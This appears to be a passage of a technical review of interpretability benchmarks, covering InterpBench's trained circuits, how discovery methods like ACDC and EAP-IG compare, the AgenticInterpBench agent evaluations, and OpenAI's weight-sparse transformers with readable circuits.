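To check whether the models resemble ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues trained comparison networks on the same tasks without any constraints. In one check, on an MLP that implements the proportion task, the KL divergence from the ordinary network's weight distribution was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

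As another check, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on all three kinds of model at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they mean-ablated the components that ACDC rejected and measured the accuracy of the remaining circuit. They then correlated each kind of model's accuracy with the ordinary network's. On five tasks, the correlation was 0.57 for Tracr models, 0.80 for strictly trained ones and 0.86 for those trained without the strictness loss. Training the spare heads not to affect the output may therefore make a model somewhat less realistic, though they consider the difference too small to support a firm claim.

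These checks show that the models are more realistic than Tracr's, but the standard of comparison is a tiny network that has learned one task. A comparison with GPT-2 small is less flattering. Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a component changes the model's answer on IOI prompts. In their own IOI model, this happened at least 48% of the time for every labelled component and at most 0.1% of the time for the unlabelled ones. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for the rest, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. (They left out the first layer's MLP, which has no clear label and changed the answer 99.9% of the time.)

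A method that can separate 48% from 0.1% may fail to separate 2.8% from 0.9%. Errors in the published labels could explain part of the overlap in GPT-2 small, but the effects there are also much smaller, presumably because the model spreads the task over more components.

### Which method finds the circuit

Gupta and colleagues then ran five discovery methods on the 16 main models and calculated the AUROC for connections on each. ACDC came out ahead of the others, but not always by much:

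| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |

The middle column is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, and 0.5 means no difference.

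The last two rows look inconsistent because the smaller difference has the smaller p-value. The paper attributes the p-values to a Mann–Whitney test, which does not match scores by model. With 16 scores per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for the last row. The reported values look like those of a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. A paired test makes sense because every method ran on the same models, and it can detect a small but consistent advantage.

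The clearest new result is that ACDC beats the version of subnetwork probing that selects components, because the earlier comparison on published circuits had not shown which was better. But much of the gap may arise because this version is scored on connections, which it does not select individually. When Gupta and colleagues let subnetwork probing select connections directly, most of ACDC's advantage disappeared.

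The difference between EAP-IG and ACDC is not significant (p = 0.099), but with only 16 models, this result is compatible with a modest advantage for ACDC. Their conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC is therefore too strong. The practical reason to use EAP-IG is that it scores about as well and takes far less compute.

Plain EAP did by far the worst, although Syed and colleagues had found that it beat ACDC on two of the three published circuits they tested. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every answer was right. For the classification tasks, EAP used the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer, so at p = 0.999 the gradient is only −0.001.

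EAP takes its gradient on the clean prompt, where the loss is almost flat, so the gradient can poorly predict what happens when a patch changes the answer. Small gradients would do no harm if they shrank every score by the same factor. The model should be less certain on EAP-IG's blended inputs, which would explain why EAP-IG does so much better. Plain EAP's score may therefore partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the benchmark's models.

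### Testing InterpBench with other ablations

Training enforced the InterpBench labels with one kind of intervention, so it is worth checking whether they hold under others. Gupta and colleagues did this for the 16 main models. They ablated the unlabelled components one at a time, then mean-ablated all of them together. Some of the results were:

| Task | Largest effect of one unlabelled component, resample | Largest effect, zero | Accuracy with all unlabelled components mean-ablated |
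|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Open minus closed brackets | 0.00 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Repeating tokens incrementally | 0.00 | 0.01 | 64% |
| Spam detection | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Classifying emojis by sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

An effect is the share of outputs that changed. In the two tasks with numerical answers (the first two rows), an output counts as changed if it differs by at least 0.05.

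Many labels fail under zero ablation. In the bracket model, half the unlabelled components changed the output at least 75% of the time when zeroed. In the spam model, zeroing the labelled components had no effect, while zeroing one unlabelled component changed 10% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Zeroing removes the constants that the strictness loss permits, which could explain much of the damage.

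The model that repeats tokens lost over a third of its accuracy when all the unlabelled components were mean-ablated together, although mean-ablating any one of them had no measurable effect. Constant outputs do not explain the last column, because if a component added the same vector at a given position on every prompt, replacing that vector with its average there would change nothing.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components at once pushes the model into an unfamiliar state. I think redundancy is at least as likely, because these models were trained with the first version of the method, which swapped only one unlabelled component at a time. Two unlabelled heads that can substitute for each other would produce this pattern.

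The strict tolerance also lowers accuracy on the numerical tasks. The proportion model's accuracy rises from 0% to 29% if errors of up to 0.1 count as correct, and to 84% at 0.25. But the right answers all lie between 0 and 1, so 0.25 is a large error.

Some of the "yes" labels also depend on the ablation method. In a model that copies its input, one labelled component never changed the output under resample or mean ablation, but under zero ablation every labelled component changed it 35% of the time. This case is similar to that of the connection that carries only positions in the compiled proportion model.

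The InterpBench labels are therefore well established for resample ablation of single components. That favours methods such as ACDC, which usually relies on the same kind of ablation. If a method that uses zero ablation selects an unlabelled head in the bracket model, the benchmark counts the selection as an error, even though the method may have described that model accurately.

Gupta and colleagues defend the small size of their models by calling the benchmark a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in such a simple model will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This is reasonable when the failure comes from the method itself, but less convincing when it comes from something peculiar to the benchmark, such as unusually small gradients. A low score is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method.

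A high score is harder to interpret. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), who use InterpBench models for their own benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, acknowledge that the circuits are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in naturally trained language models. Part of the reason is that ordinary training has no term that penalises a head for helping with a task assigned to another head, so it can leave in place the backups that InterpBench's later training discourages.

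### Labelling what each component does

Known circuits are also useful for testing explanations. Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 InterpBench models, leaving out IOI because an AI system might remember the published analysis. They traced each labelled component back to the RASP variable it implements and wrote a short description of its role. They also gave it one of five tags:

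| Tag | Component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of the current token | 15 |
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Head | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | Head | Moves a token from one position to another | 11 |

This gives 163 annotated components, only 43 of which are heads. The circuits average about two components each, so most are far simpler than IOI.

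In the InterpBench version of the proportion model, the first layer's MLP is an indicator for "x", and head 1.2 is an aggregator. HyVE, an AI agent that Khan and colleagues designed to explain such components, worked out the MLP's role by experiment. The MLP's output on "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs on other tokens, which were less than 0.1 apart from each other. HyVE then swapped the outputs for "x" and "c", and the model's answers shifted almost entirely to those for the swapped token.

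HyVE follows a fixed procedure of observing a component, proposing a role and testing it with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Language model | Correct tags | Description score | Task identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
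| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The agent knows whether each component is a head or an MLP, so it would get 64% of the tags right by always answering "aggregator" for heads and "mapper" for MLPs. Qwen's 67% is barely better. The description score is more informative. Two AI judges rate each description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower rating counts. On a sample of the components, these ratings agreed well with human judges' ratings.

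An agent can also identify the task without understanding the circuit, because it sees examples of inputs and outputs. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that received the same information but no fixed procedure. Each identified the task 77% of the time. But Claude Code ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the 31 tasks, and on four it identified the task from the examples without loading the model.

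Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, by applying it to ten components that the model uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's ten descriptions as correct, compared with six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Because there was no program that defined the components' roles, Khan and colleagues had to establish the reference roles with their own interventions, so those roles are open to the same doubts as any other reference circuit.

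### Models trained to have readable circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without specifying which algorithm the models should implement. They forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, in the hope that whatever circuits the models learned would be easier to read.

One method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models trained this way, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

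A circuit in these models is much more detailed than a list of heads. Its nodes are single neurons, single channels within an attention head, and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream. Its edges are individual non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the average loss at 0.15. If this is cross-entropy loss, it corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each removed node's activation with its average over the training data. At any loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

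In the simplest example, a circuit with 12 nodes and nine edges closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. This description is far more specific than saying that a head "moves names", and readers can follow every step in the weights.

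Zero weights also make some labels certain. If the weight between a neuron and a residual channel is zero, the neuron cannot read from that channel directly, so that connection is not in the circuit, whichever ablation is used. A non-zero weight shows only that a connection exists. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them, which Gao and colleagues had to find by pruning.

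They therefore rely on the same kinds of test as researchers who study GPT-2 small. Performance held up when they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, and dropped severely when they ablated only the circuit. The first result is partly guaranteed by the pruning, which keeps whatever is needed to reach the target loss under mean ablation, so the second is more independent evidence. They also removed by hand a few nodes that the pruning had left in despite having almost no effect, and used activation patching to check their descriptions of the rest.

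Gao and colleagues' strongest evidence for a circuit's role comes from a failure they predicted. In another task, the model must close a list of numbers with either one bracket or two. According to their analysis, an attention head marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Adding numbers to the list dilutes the average, so they predicted errors on longer lists. The complete, unpruned model did often fail to close long nested lists correctly, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This result tests the proposed mechanism without ablating anything, though it doesn't establish every label in the circuit.

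Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They have also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. As a possible way around this, they have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, using learned layers called bridges to translate activations between the two. The training rewards the pair for predicting well when part of the computation runs in the sparse model and the rest in the dense one. A circuit found in the sparse model might then help explain the dense one, but the results so far are preliminary.
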